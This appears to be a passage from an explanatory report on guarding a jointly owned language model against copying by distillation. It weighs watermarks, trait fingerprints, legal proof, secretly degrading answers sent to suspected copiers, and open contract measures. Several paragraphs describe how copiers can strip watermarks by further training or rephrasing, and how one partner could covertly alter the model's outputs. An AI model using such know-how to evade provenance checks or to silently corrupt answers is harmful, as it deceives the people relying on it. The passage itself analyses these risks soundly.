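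Further training can weaken a watermark because nothing in it rewards the student for keeping the pattern. Training on ordinary text pulls the student's word choices back towards normal, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whichever half of the vocabulary they use. The copier can also have another model rephrase the answers before training on them. Javaheri and colleagues note that subtle patterns in text often don't survive rephrasing.

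A fingerprint is any other recognisable trait that a student acquires from its teacher. PART accidentally leaves one by reducing self-talk from 2.9 per cent of the words in the original traces to 0.4 per cent in the rewritten ones. Ding and colleagues found that a simple word count could identify 88 per cent of rewritten traces while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the originals. But many models don't use self-talk such as "Hmm", so its absence couldn't show which teacher a student had learned from. A secret key is better evidence, and the partners could use a different key for each institution's answers to find out whose copies were used to train the student.

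Even a clear match shows only that a student model learned from the joint model's text, not that A broke the contract. A's staff may have published answers that another company later collected from the web. The partners also need access to the suspected student to test it, and A could keep a copy for internal use, where nobody outside A can query it.

Proof makes a penalty more likely. In the earlier penalty example, if watermarks raised the chance of proving a breach from one in five to one in two, the expected cost of copying would rise from 11 to 26 per cent of the training run's cost. But by the time the partners have proof, A has a working model. A court can order A to delete it, but can't easily recover copies that A has passed on, and a company abroad may ignore the order.

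### Altering a suspect's answers in secret

The US agencies' September advisory recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. A copier whose accounts are banned knows immediately and opens new ones, but one that receives subtly worse answers may not notice, and may keep paying for them and using computing power to train on them.

However, the provider has to be right about whom it suspects. In the earlier false-alarm example, a classifier wrongly flagged about 10,000 honest requests, ten for every one from a copier. At the medium settings in Dao and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. If the provider altered every flagged answer and accuracy fell by the same amount, roughly 1,000 honest requests would get a wrong answer instead of a right one.

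The copier may also be better protected from those wrong answers than the customer is. Someone collecting solutions to 10,000 mathematics problems often already has the correct answers and can discard every trace that doesn't match, while honest users usually ask because they don't know the answer. Some flagged requests may come from people who don't know which model they are using, because another company has secretly forwarded their questions.

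Unlike a customer who is banned by mistake, one who receives altered answers doesn't know there is anything to appeal. Anthropic has already had to apologize for putting invisible limits on Fable 5.

The risk of a false alarm is especially high for institution A because its normal use already resembles copying. If its doctors rely on the joint model to summarise medical records, a secretly altered summary could harm a patient. A has also paid for a quarter of the model, and would have good reason to leave the partnership if it found out about the alterations.

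How the partners share the model determines whether one of them could secretly alter answers. In a split model, D calculates the final probabilities, so it could shift them before choosing each word, and A, B and C might never know. D would still see the original probabilities, so altering the answers wouldn't protect the model from D. In sealed hardware or under MPC, the partners agree on the program in advance, so they could all see any code that alters answers.

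Open measures are better for a known partner. The contract could say that the joint model shows shortened reasoning for bulk jobs and full reasoning to staff who need to check its work. If the other institutions suspect from the logs that A is building a training set, they can pause the job and ask for an explanation. If they are wrong, the pause delays A by a few days but doesn't make any of the answers it has already used false.
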